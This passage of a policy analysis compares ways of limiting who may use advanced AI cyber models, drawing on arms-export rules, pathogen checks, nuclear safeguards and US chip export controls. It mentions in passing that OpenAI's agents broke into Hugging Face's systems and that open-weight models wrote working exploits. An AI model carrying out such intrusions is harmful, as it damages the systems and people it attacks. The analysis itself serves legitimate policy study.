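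That would probably keep a banned model away from most ordinary companies and some careless criminals. It would do much less against a foreign intelligence service with its own servers and a copy of the weights. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities and proposes cooperation with China, so his answer depends on an agreement that doesn't exist yet.

It is also unclear how much harm these models are doing. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no logs with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model he used.

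### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government has tried before to keep powerful software from spreading. In the 1990s it used export controls to restrict strong encryption, and it investigated the author of PGP, a popular encryption program, for exporting "munitions". The policy failed because strong encryption became freely available around the world. Solicitors Journal (2026) recounts that the controls then held back American companies without doing much for national security. Internet connections now routinely use encryption that would have been illegal to export under those controls.

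Solicitors Journal points out two differences between encryption and powerful AI. Companies distributed encryption as software, whereas the provider of a hosted model keeps it on its own servers and can cut off access. The best models also usually need hardware on the scale of a data centre, while the encryption program PGP ran on a home computer.

The first difference disappears once a comparable open-weight model exists. The second is already a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because an attacker can rent the hardware. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

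Encryption also differs from AI in ways that favour controls on AI. Once people had encryption that nobody could break, they had little need for anything stronger, so delaying its spread achieved little. AI models keep improving, and a defender who gets the better model first can fix flaws that a later attacker would have used. Encryption also mainly protects its users, whereas a model that writes exploits can directly help someone attack a hospital. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore good evidence that controls on AI won't last, but weak evidence that a six-month delay is worthless.

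### Defenders need what the classifiers block

AI Village argues that defenders need to find flaws in code quickly because attackers now exploit new ones sooner. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers would want to know which of their fixes an attacker could use this way, but Fable 5's classifiers would probably block them from using the model to find out.

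Defenders can use open-weight models instead. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That works, but it leaves defenders with a model several months behind the best one.

If defenders are to have the best model with fewer safeguards, someone must decide who counts as a defender. VKTR reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5, it already planned to extend access to Mythos 5 through trusted programmes for security organisations and some life-science researchers. Even Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

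Restricting the model can still greatly reduce the number of users whose access is in dispute. Most users, like the restaurant chain, never need to write an exploit, so a provider can admit them without checking their nationality or their security, provided its classifiers reliably block attempts to write one. But this doesn't help a provider choose between the careless American security firm and the careful foreign one, because both need the abilities that the classifiers block.

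## How arms, pathogen and nuclear rules combine nationality with requirements

Governments were deciding who may handle missile designs, anthrax and uranium long before they had to decide who may use AI models. Under US rules on arms and pathogens and international rules on nuclear supply, access depends on both country and compliance with requirements, but the weight given to country varies greatly.

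### The old arms rule and its conflict with allied law

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) generally require US approval before an American company sends technical data, such as drawings of a helicopter part, to a foreign company. Until 2011, that approval did not automatically cover all the foreign company's employees. A Canadian firm, for example, needed further permission for an employee who also held another nationality (a dual national) or who held only the nationality of another country (a third-country national).

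Arms rules could also exclude people because of their birthplace. *Application des normes ITAR* (2008), a statement by Quebec's human rights commission, describes a student who was born in Haiti and had been a Canadian citizen for almost 30 years. Bell Helicopter accepted him and 14 others for internships, then told him when he was due to start that his birthplace excluded him. The commission investigated and considered this discriminatory, and Bell settled with him on confidential terms. The commission did not object to security checks at arms makers but wanted the checks to ignore a person's origin.

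Another Bell intern, Jaime Vargas, had worked there for four weeks and received good reviews. He had done nothing to become a greater risk, but according to Canadian HR Reporter's *U.S. government bans workers from certain countries from working on defence contracts*, he said the United States had added Venezuela to its list of barred countries during his internship.

The American rules conflicted with local law for employers in other countries. *Export Controls*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that employment law in Canada and the United Kingdom strictly limited the use of data on citizenship. In Australia, defence companies asked for exemptions from discrimination law so they could obey the American rules. A tribunal in Victoria gave BAE Systems a restricted exemption in 2008, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *VCAT Considers Exemption under Equal Opportunity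 Act*. But the commissioner in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) refused a similar request in June 2010 after considering it for two and a half years, according to a document published by the ACT Parliamentary Counsel (2011).

That August, the State Department proposed to change the rule. In its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2010), the department conceded that the rule had become a human rights issue and a source of friction with allies "without a commensurate gain in national security". It added that most diversions of controlled arms appeared to happen outside approved licences, not through properly screened employees of foreign companies.

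This evidence against the old rule is useful but weaker than it looks. Officials were describing a period when the rule was in force, so diversions by foreign employees may have been few partly because the rule kept risky employees out. The officials also published no figures.

### What replaced it

The new rule, section 126.18, took effect in August 2011. It lets an approved foreign company share unclassified military items with dual and third-country nationals on its staff without seeking US approval for each employee, if it takes steps to prevent diversion. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or screen the employee itself and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

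The screening checks for "substantive contacts" with countries on a US list of restricted destinations. eCFR's current *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* gives examples such as regular travel to such a country, a home or income there, business relationships, and continuing contact with its agents or nationals. It also states that "nationality does not, in and of itself, prohibit access to defense articles", but an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

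Suppose the analyst in Munich has a colleague with a Chinese passport and no green card, and their firm is approved to receive American drawings. Under the old policy, the firm needed further approval because of his passport alone. Under the contact test, he might pass if he left China as a child and has no ties there. A German colleague who spends every other month with a business partner in Shanghai would look like the greater risk by the same test, but the firm would not have to screen the German, because the rule requires screening only for dual and third-country nationals.

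Having a relative in a restricted country does not automatically disqualify anyone from access. In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the final rule with replies to public comments, the Department of State explained that it did not intend to refuse access over family contact that posed no risk of diversion. It wanted closer scrutiny where a relative worked for the restricted country's government, and it wanted employees to disclose their travel so that the employer could judge each case.

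Nationality remains important elsewhere in the same regulation. An employee of an approved foreign company can now qualify in several ways:

| Route | Who can use it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Listed nationality | People who are nationals only of countries in NATO or the EU, or of Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland | Usually a non-disclosure agreement; the employee must be in one of those countries or the United States |
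| Clearance | Dual and third-country nationals with a clearance from the host government | Use must stay within the approved country and licence |
| Contact screening | Dual and third-country nationals who pass the employer's screening | Non-disclosure agreement; employer keeps the screening records for five years |
| Specific approval | A person or nationality that the US government approves | A request to Washington, which may fail |

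The two middle routes are legally a fallback for cases where a country's own law prevents the company from using the list of friendly nationalities. So a Belgian engineer in Canada can qualify largely through her passport, while a Haitian one needs a clearance or a screening. The company must also be covered by a US approval, which Washington generally refuses for China and the other most restricted countries. The reform therefore replaced one country test on employees and left the country test on destinations unchanged.

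One commenter wanted to keep nationality or place of birth as the standard, and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia for passing American military technology to China. The Department of State replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, so a rule about foreign companies' employees would not have affected their cases. It added that they would have failed the contact test.

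The first half of this reply is convincing against a citizenship test, because all three men would have passed one. A birthplace test would have flagged them, but it would also have flagged every other American born abroad. The second half is easier to argue in hindsight, after a trial. Before then, an employer learns about contacts mainly by asking, and a spy can lie.

### Who checks, and how the arms rule has worked

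The employer does the screening, and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department office in charge, can demand the records. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, DDTC told companies that "substantive contact" was a discretionary standard and that they should ask DDTC about specific cases only as a last resort. It also said that any level of host-government clearance was enough, and that the American exporter did not have to confirm that the foreign company had a screening plan.

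This saves officials from judging thousands of foreign employees, but the result then depends on how carefully each company asks its questions. Companies have good reason to be careful, because a wilful violation of the Arms Export Control Act can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the US government can also cut the company off from American technology.

Saab Australia, part of the Swedish defence group, described how the rule works in practice when it asked the Queensland Industrial Relations Commission (2025) for an exemption from discrimination law. The company was an authorised recipient under almost 140 ITAR approvals, and more than 700 of its 1,071 workers were in roles that needed access to controlled technology. Its head of ethics and compliance said that Saab had to establish workers' nationality, confirm they were not nationals of the most restricted countries, and screen them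 for contacts. Saab did not consider it practical to seek US approval for individual workers, which could take 9 to 15 months per person and meant giving a foreign government intimate details of that person's life.

The company still used nationality as a filter 13 years after the rule meant to make it less important. Saab Australia also asked a tribunal in Victoria for permission to collect workers' past citizenships. A cautious employer with 140 approvals to protect may well find it safer to move an engineer it has doubts about to another project than to defend a judgement about his contacts.

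The Queensland commission granted the exemption. By then Australia had introduced its own nationality rule. Since September 2024, it has been an offence there to supply controlled defence technology to a "foreign person" unless an exception applies, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

In July 2026 the ACT's discrimination commissioner finally granted BAE a three-year exemption as well. The ACT Human Rights Commission's *Discrimination (BAE Systems Entities) Exemption 2026* (2026) lets BAE consider nationality when it assigns work on ITAR material, but only after taking all reasonable steps to avoid discriminating, including asking the State Department to approve an excluded worker's nationality. BAE must also explain to workers why they are being transferred, keep nationality from being obvious on security passes, and report every year on how many people the exemption affected.

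For military technology, the US government came to regard nationality alone as a poor reason to exclude an employee of an approved foreign company, though none of this shows whether contact screening catches spies. The June 2026 order on Claude instead required a licence for every foreign national. Lutnick's exemption two weeks later was looser than the arms rule in one respect, since its published terms let foreign employees of listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a clearance or contact screening.

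### The Select Agent Program

American rules on dangerous pathogens rely more on requirements. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together, covers organisms and toxins such as the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. Any laboratory in the United States that wants to hold them must normally register, whether it belongs to a university, a company or the government.

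A laboratory applying for registration lists the biological agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. It needs a security plan, and inspectors visit before it gets a certificate. It must typically renew the certificate at least every three years. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024, and officials carried out 196 inspections that year.

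Each person who will have access also needs an FBI security risk assessment. The applicant must be in the United States and submit a form and fingerprints. Analysts then search criminal, immigration, mental health and counterterrorism records, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). Approval lasts three years, during which the FBI receives an automatic notice if the approved person is arrested. The FBI also enrols every foreign-born applicant in a separate Homeland Security alert system, so naturalised Americans get some extra monitoring because they were born abroad.

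Most of the grounds for refusal concern conduct or legal status, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, or unlawful presence in the United States. Using marijuana within the past year counts even in a state where it is legal. The FBI can also find a person from any country ineligible on reasonable suspicion of being an agent of a foreign power.

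One ground for denying access is nationality. Nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as repeated supporters of international terrorism, such as Iran or North Korea, cannot have access unless they are US permanent residents, regardless of their records or the quality of their laboratories. A separate part of the same provision bars anyone, including an American, who acts for such a government or under its control.

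The nationality bar and the control test fit together awkwardly. If the worry is that Iran's government will direct a scientist, the control test already covers him once officials know about it. The nationality bar is presumably meant to catch the cases they don't know about, even though it also wrongly excludes an Iranian virologist who fled that government. The bar is at least narrow. Chinese and Russian nationals go through the same assessment as Danes because their countries are not designated, although both countries come up far more in discussions of AI misuse than most designated ones.

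A laboratory that breaks the rules can agree to a corrective plan, lose its registration, or face fines and a criminal investigation. In 2024, one organisation entered a corrective plan, none lost its registration or had it suspended, and officials notified the FBI of 14 matters.

From the programme's start in 2003 to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people restricted, about one in 177. In 2024 it identified 18, seven of whom were in the United States unlawfully. The total of 500 doesn't show how many people the nationality bar excluded, since a scientist who knows he is ineligible has little reason to apply.

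The Federal Select Agent Program reports that regulated work has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the public since 2003. In 2024 it recorded nine losses, 273 accidental releases and no thefts. That is a good record, but the programme is reporting on itself, and nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without it.

The hardest problem for pathogen rules is an insider with a clean record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a citizen with authorised access, and a nationality test would have admitted him. Colleagues and managers may notice changes in a person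 that a database check would miss. For the most dangerous agents, CDC guidance now describes suitability assessments by the employer, both before someone gets access and while they have it.

The programme also can't inspect a laboratory it doesn't know about. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, an article on a training company's website, cites a federal notice that reported at least 100 discoveries of these agents or toxins at unregistered facilities. Many of these could be forgotten samples in old freezers, but they were still outside the system of checks.

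### Nuclear supply and the exception for India

Nuclear supply rules mostly apply to whole countries, but their central test is whether a requirement is met. Under Article III of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved is under international safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium, visit its plants, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

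In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting governments, adopted a rule requiring buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not only on the imported reactor or fuel. US law had made this a general condition of American nuclear cooperation in 1978.

Even under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nationality comes first. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. Those five don't have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but Japan does, and no amount of compliance would move it into their group.

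If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, and suppliers can stop selling to it. Inspections have had mixed results. Iraq hid a weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the IAEA learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the government's account of its plutonium in 1992. Verification had worked, but North Korea still expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a weapon in 2006.

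India never joined the treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test led to the creation of the Suppliers Group. India tested again in 1998 and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors, so it did not meet the group's condition.

The United States nevertheless wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China, so it asked for an exception. In September 2008 the group's 45 governments agreed. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on testing. Its plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those still being built, under safeguards and left the other eight outside them.

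Supporters could say that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that India had a good record of not selling nuclear technology to others. Critics replied that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. Both sides were probably right. The exception had real conditions, but they were written for one country. Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons and had stayed outside the treaty, could not get the same treatment by offering to meet them. Pakistan did have a much worse export record, because its leading nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had run a network that sold weapons technology. China still supplied Pakistan with more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

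India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so the bargain has not collapsed as feared. But a government that had accepted full safeguards could fairly ask what it had gained by complying when a strategically useful state got the fuel without accepting them. If governments waived a published requirement for AI access for favoured partners, others would likewise have less reason to comply with it.

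### What carries over to hosted AI models

A provider of a hosted model has better tools than any of these regulators because it can watch how a customer uses the model and suspend the account. A company that receives missile drawings can copy them, and a laboratory that receives anthrax can grow more. The supplier may learn of a diversion only years later, if at all. The model provider can therefore take the risk of admitting some applicants whom an arms official would refuse.

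Monitoring a model is also harder because a log may not show whether a request is legitimate. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and find that some is missing, but someone who sees a request for an exploit in a log may have no way to tell whether the customer has permission to test the target.

The arms rule offers AI providers a practical way to handle organisations with foreign staff. A provider could approve a German company, require it to screen the people who will use the model, and inspect the records if something goes wrong. It could also accept a German security clearance, as DDTC does, since the German government knows more about its residents than an American AI company can find out. The Select Agent Program also includes renewal every three years and notice of later arrests, but a private provider has no access to FBI records and would need a government's help to do anything similar.

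The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that visitors to pathogen laboratories whose duties never give them access to an agent need no assessment and can enter with an approved escort. The trusted operator that *Asymmetry by Design* proposes for weakly defended utilities would have a role similar to the escort's.

The Select Agent Program's individual checks, which include fingerprinting, could not be extended to the many millions of people who use public AI models. The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals. At that pace, approving a million users would take about 237 years. But the 8,902 people with approved access to pathogens are similar in number to the "thousands" of individuals that OpenAI was admitting to its cyber programme in April. Individual checks are therefore feasible for the models or abilities that providers withhold from the public.

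The older systems also move too slowly for AI. Of the 15 new laboratory applications under review in 2024, two dated from 2019. Such delays do little harm to security, because a pathogen is about as dangerous after five years as before. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, a defender who waited the 9 to 15 months that Saab described would get access only after attackers could download a comparable model.

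## AI rules that combine country and compliance

Two recent US rules on AI also use both tests. They govern the advanced chips that companies need to train and run large models, not who may send prompts to a model such as Mythos 5. They are still relevant because officials had to define in detail which countries they trusted, what security they required and what evidence they would accept.

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The document that rescinded it also introduced the remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. This rule covers data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

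### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for some buyers, depending mainly on where they were based.

The favoured group was the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies there could generally buy the best chips without a licence, but had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies outside the group or rent any outsider enough computing power to train a top model.

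China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing strict controls, which meant officials would refuse a licence by default. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included Portugal, Poland, India and Brazil.

A buyer in a favoured country could not use the easy route if its headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the group of favoured countries. The Munich firm that employs the Chinese analyst has a parent in Singapore, so it could not have used that route, but a German-owned competitor in the same city could have.

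### How an operator in the middle group could get more chips

BIS measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use for AI, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. Dividing an allowance by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

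| Route | Who shared the allowance | TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | One buyer | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | All buyers in a country who used this route | 790 million in total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, after the country's government gave security assurances | The same | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

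Officials would normally have approved ordinary licences until a country had used up its allowance, and then refused them. A Portuguese company buying 20,000 H100s would have used two fifths of Portugal's three-year allowance. Its chips would not have counted against the national total if it had become a "national validated end user", a data-centre operator vetted by BIS.

Companies from the favoured group could apply for a "universal" version, a single approval that let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could keep no more than 25% of their AI computing power in countries outside the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

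The rules for validated operators included all five kinds of compliance requirement, from proof of identity to continuing duties. An operator needed a record of maintaining good security, obeying US export law and respecting human rights, or at least a credible plan for doing so. Officials also checked whether the operator had owners in an embargoed country or was under influence from one. The operator could not let anyone use the chips for unlawful surveillance or for the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries.

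An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met security requirements based on FedRAMP High, a demanding US standard for government cloud services. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. After approval, the operator had to report its chips to BIS twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits.

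The staffing rules screened people by work history rather than nationality. The operator had to deny unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for an embargoed country's government, army or intelligence service. Someone who had worked for a private company based in such a country could still qualify after further checks on continuing ties. A Chinese engineer who had only worked in Lisbon would therefore have qualified more easily than a Portuguese engineer who had spent five years at a company in Shenzhen. This resembles the contact test in the arms rules, but it applied to everyone with unescorted access, not only to people with a foreign nationality.

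Compliance could offset only part of the disadvantage of being in the middle group. An operator could get National status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose that status if either government ended the arrangement. BIS also set company allowances to trail, by about 12 months, the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Even a validated operator needed separate permission to train one of those models in a middle-group country.

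### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule controlled one kind of access to models by requiring a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS used the amount of computing as a stand-in for the model's abilities.

Meeting the security and staffing requirements helped only companies from the favoured group to obtain such weights. If a site met the requirements, these companies could receive the weights there without a licence, even in a middle-group country. A French company could have kept the weights in its own data centre in Brazil. A Brazilian company whose data centre met the same requirements would have needed a licence, which officials would have refused by default.

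BIS exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. It reasoned that nobody would steal a weaker model when a better one was free. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. If open-weight models had stayed about four months behind the leading closed ones, the lag Epoch AI measured in 2026, a leading closed model might have become exempt within half a year of its release.

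The Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an API. BIS presented this as a benefit, since people everywhere could use the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. But seventeen months later, in June 2026, Lutnick's letter required a licence for foreign nationals to use Fable 5 through an API.

The Diffusion Rule and the June order also treated foreign staff differently. The Diffusion Rule waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of companies from the favoured group, including American ones. A Chinese researcher at Anthropic could therefore have worked with the model's weights without a licence under the rule's new control. Under the June order, she needed a licence even to send the model a prompt.

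### The case for the Diffusion Rule, and the complaint about Portugal

A ban on shipping chips to China doesn't stop Chinese companies from buying them elsewhere. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls. The government could refuse chips to all of those countries, but that would punish thousands of honest companies. The middle group was a compromise that gave each country moderate trust and let an operator earn more by proving that it was secure.

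This is a sensible way to use country as evidence. A company's country may help in estimating the risk of diversion, but it is weak evidence about that particular company, and an audit can provide the missing information. BIS also hoped that the limited allowances would encourage operators to meet the security conditions. It argued that a gradual spread of the largest clusters and best models would give researchers time to understand each generation's risks.

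The weakness was in how countries were grouped. Portugal is a founding member of NATO and belongs to the European Union. US arms rules already give Portuguese nationals, among others, an easier route to American military data when they work for an approved foreign company. Yet a data centre in Badajoz, Spain, could have belonged to the favoured group, while one a few miles away in Elvas, Portugal, could not.

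BIS's two criteria for the favoured group did not help a Portuguese operator much, because an operator can install alarms and vet its staff but can't change Portugal's export law. The first criterion was whether the country's government had taken measures to prevent diversion. The second was whether local conditions would encourage companies to use AI in support of the security interests of the United States and its allies.

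A supporter of the rule could reply that 50,000 H100s is a lot of computing power for a country of about ten million people, and that a company with larger plans could apply for validated status. Portugal could also have got more computing power from a foreign company with universal status. But that would have favoured American cloud companies over Portuguese ones with equally good security, because a Portuguese operator could not apply for universal status.

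Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said it would write a replacement, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The firm's later analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

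Nobody therefore knows whether operators would have improved their security to get more chips. Their response would have been a large real-world test of whether compliance rules give applicants a reason to improve.

A simpler country test remained in force. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, even if the buyer is elsewhere. After exporters asked whether this still applied, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

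For Chinese companies, compliance could count for more inside China than outside it. In January 2026, BIS began to consider applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China case by case, if applicants met certain conditions. It kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. A buyer in Shanghai could therefore have a better chance of approval than its sister company in Singapore, perhaps because officials see foreign subsidiaries as a common way around the controls.

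### The remote-access rule

The headquarters test covered companies that bought chips, but a Chinese company could instead rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. When BIS (2026) announced the new rule, it said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

The remote-access rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It also counts companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so a customer can rent about 757 of them before the licence requirement applies.

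Suppose an operator in Dublin buys 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a games company in Singapore. If the games company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the supplier needs a licence, because the 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold. Renting 700 chips would keep the total below it, at about 11.1 million. Renting 700 in Dublin and 100 in Frankfurt wouldn't avoid the rule if the two sites share workloads, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together.

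The threshold allows a good deal of ordinary business. Running at 40% of their top speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule used to identify a top model. The rule thus makes it hard for a Chinese company to train such a model on rented chips without a licence, but it does little to stop someone from using an existing open-weight model to attack a hospital, because running one takes far fewer chips.

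BIS attached the licence to the chips, which avoids the doubt over whether prompting a hosted model counts as an export, because shipping an H100 to Ireland clearly does. BIS also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, and it kept that part of the Diffusion Rule.

The licence requirement can arise after delivery. If the Dublin operator has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips but takes one on a year later, it must get a licence before providing more than the threshold. This makes the rule something like a continuing duty, because the operator has to keep checking its customers.

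Operators that were already providing this much computing power when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is apparently not enough. Those that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements contestable, so the 90-day period does not settle every question about services that companies provided before November.

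### What suppliers must find out about customers

A chip supplier usually knows the data centre it sells to, but not everyone who rents computing power there. The remote-access rule therefore makes the supplier responsible for collecting evidence about its customer's customers. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's KYC checks. These records should show whether people or companies connected to an embargoed country own or control any of the centre's customers, directly or through other firms.

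In the Dublin example, the supplier would ask how the operator identifies its customers. Someone would have to trace the games company's ownership to Shenzhen, because its Singapore registration would not be enough. The rule also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through a reseller.

If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. This gives operators a strong reason to keep good records, even if they have no Chinese customers, because poor records could delay their next delivery. For sales without a licence, the supplier must also tell the operator that it must follow BIS's KYC guidance and that a later change to restricted use will require permission.

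The records are used to establish the customer's country. They don't measure whether the games company protects its accounts, and good security won't exempt its computing power from the rule. The company can still apply for a licence, which BIS would review case by case with no presumption of refusal. But unlike the operators who could have applied for validated status in 2025, it has no published list of security measures that would qualify it for an allowance.

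Purpose can matter in one narrow case. The rule excludes computing power that a company uses only for a qualifying commercial recommender system, which is software that chooses which products or videos to show people. To use this exclusion, the company must file with BIS. A Chinese retailer can therefore get computing power for recommendations that it would need a licence to get for training a general model.

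### Five more countries and the exemption for American firms

The same rule adds a test based on location. Suppliers now need a licence to send specified advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the US government considers diversion from those countries a particular risk. BIS can add more countries. It reviews applications based on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

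This part of the rule requires no licence if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Instead, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and its computing power.

Two neighbouring operators in Malaysia with the same locks, guards and staff checks could therefore face different rules. The American-owned one could receive chips after its supplier arranged the reports, while the Malaysian one would have to wait for a licence decision that depended partly on its government. Even with the exemption, the American operator would be subject to the remote-access threshold if it rented chips to Chinese customers.

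US courts and officials can reach the American company's parent more easily, which is a reason to treat the company differently. But an American owner doesn't guarantee honest staff in Malaysia, and a Malaysian company may have better controls. The Diffusion Rule at least offered the Malaysian operator a way to become validated. BIS has now removed the special authorisation for data centres, although National Law Review notes that BIS's older, general validated-user programme remains.

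### What each rule tests

The rules ask for some of the same information, such as who owns a company, but use it differently.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main country test | The chip buyer's location, headquarters and ultimate parent | The headquarters and ultimate parent of the data centre's customers |
| Main compliance requirement | Security, staff checks, audits and reports by the operator | Records that show who the customers are and who owns them |
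| Effect of good compliance | A larger allowance for operators in the middle group | The supplier can show that it has no reason to know of a restricted customer |
| What a Chinese-owned company can earn through good security | No allowance | No set allowance, though it can seek a licence |
| Status | Never enforced; BIS has rescinded most of it | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Under the Diffusion Rule, compliance could partly make up for an operator's country. A Polish operator that passed the audits could get many more chips than one that didn't, though neither could be treated as well as a German one. Under the remote-access rule, suppliers and data centres do most of the compliance work, which is meant to ensure that the country test is applied accurately. Calling both "KYC rules" would hide this difference.

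The remote-access rule's approach makes sense if its purpose is to slow AI development in China. Morrison Foerster describes the chip controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier models. A Chinese company's security is irrelevant to that purpose, because even an honest, well-guarded company can train a model that strengthens China. Security and conduct matter much more when the purpose is to stop diversion or cyberattacks.

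### What this implies for access to models

The chip rules are a poor precedent for barring foreign defenders from a cyber model. When a Danish hospital uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in its software, it doesn't get the means to build a rival model. The nearest equivalent to the chip controls' aim is to prevent foreign developers from distilling the model. A country test for that risk could restrict AI developers with owners in particular countries without restricting the hospital.

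Quantity limits also work better against distillation, which takes a great many prompts, than against hacking, where a single working exploit may be enough. For cyber models, a provider could adapt the Diffusion Rule by limiting abilities instead of volume. An operator in a country that worries the provider might start with something like Anthropic's Defense Access and get permission to write exploits after an outside audit.

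That would be fairer than the Diffusion Rule if applicants could earn full access through good security. Good security would not remove the risk that a government could compel a company to act, so the provider might reasonably keep a limit on companies exposed to that risk even if they passed an audit, as BIS did for embargoed countries.

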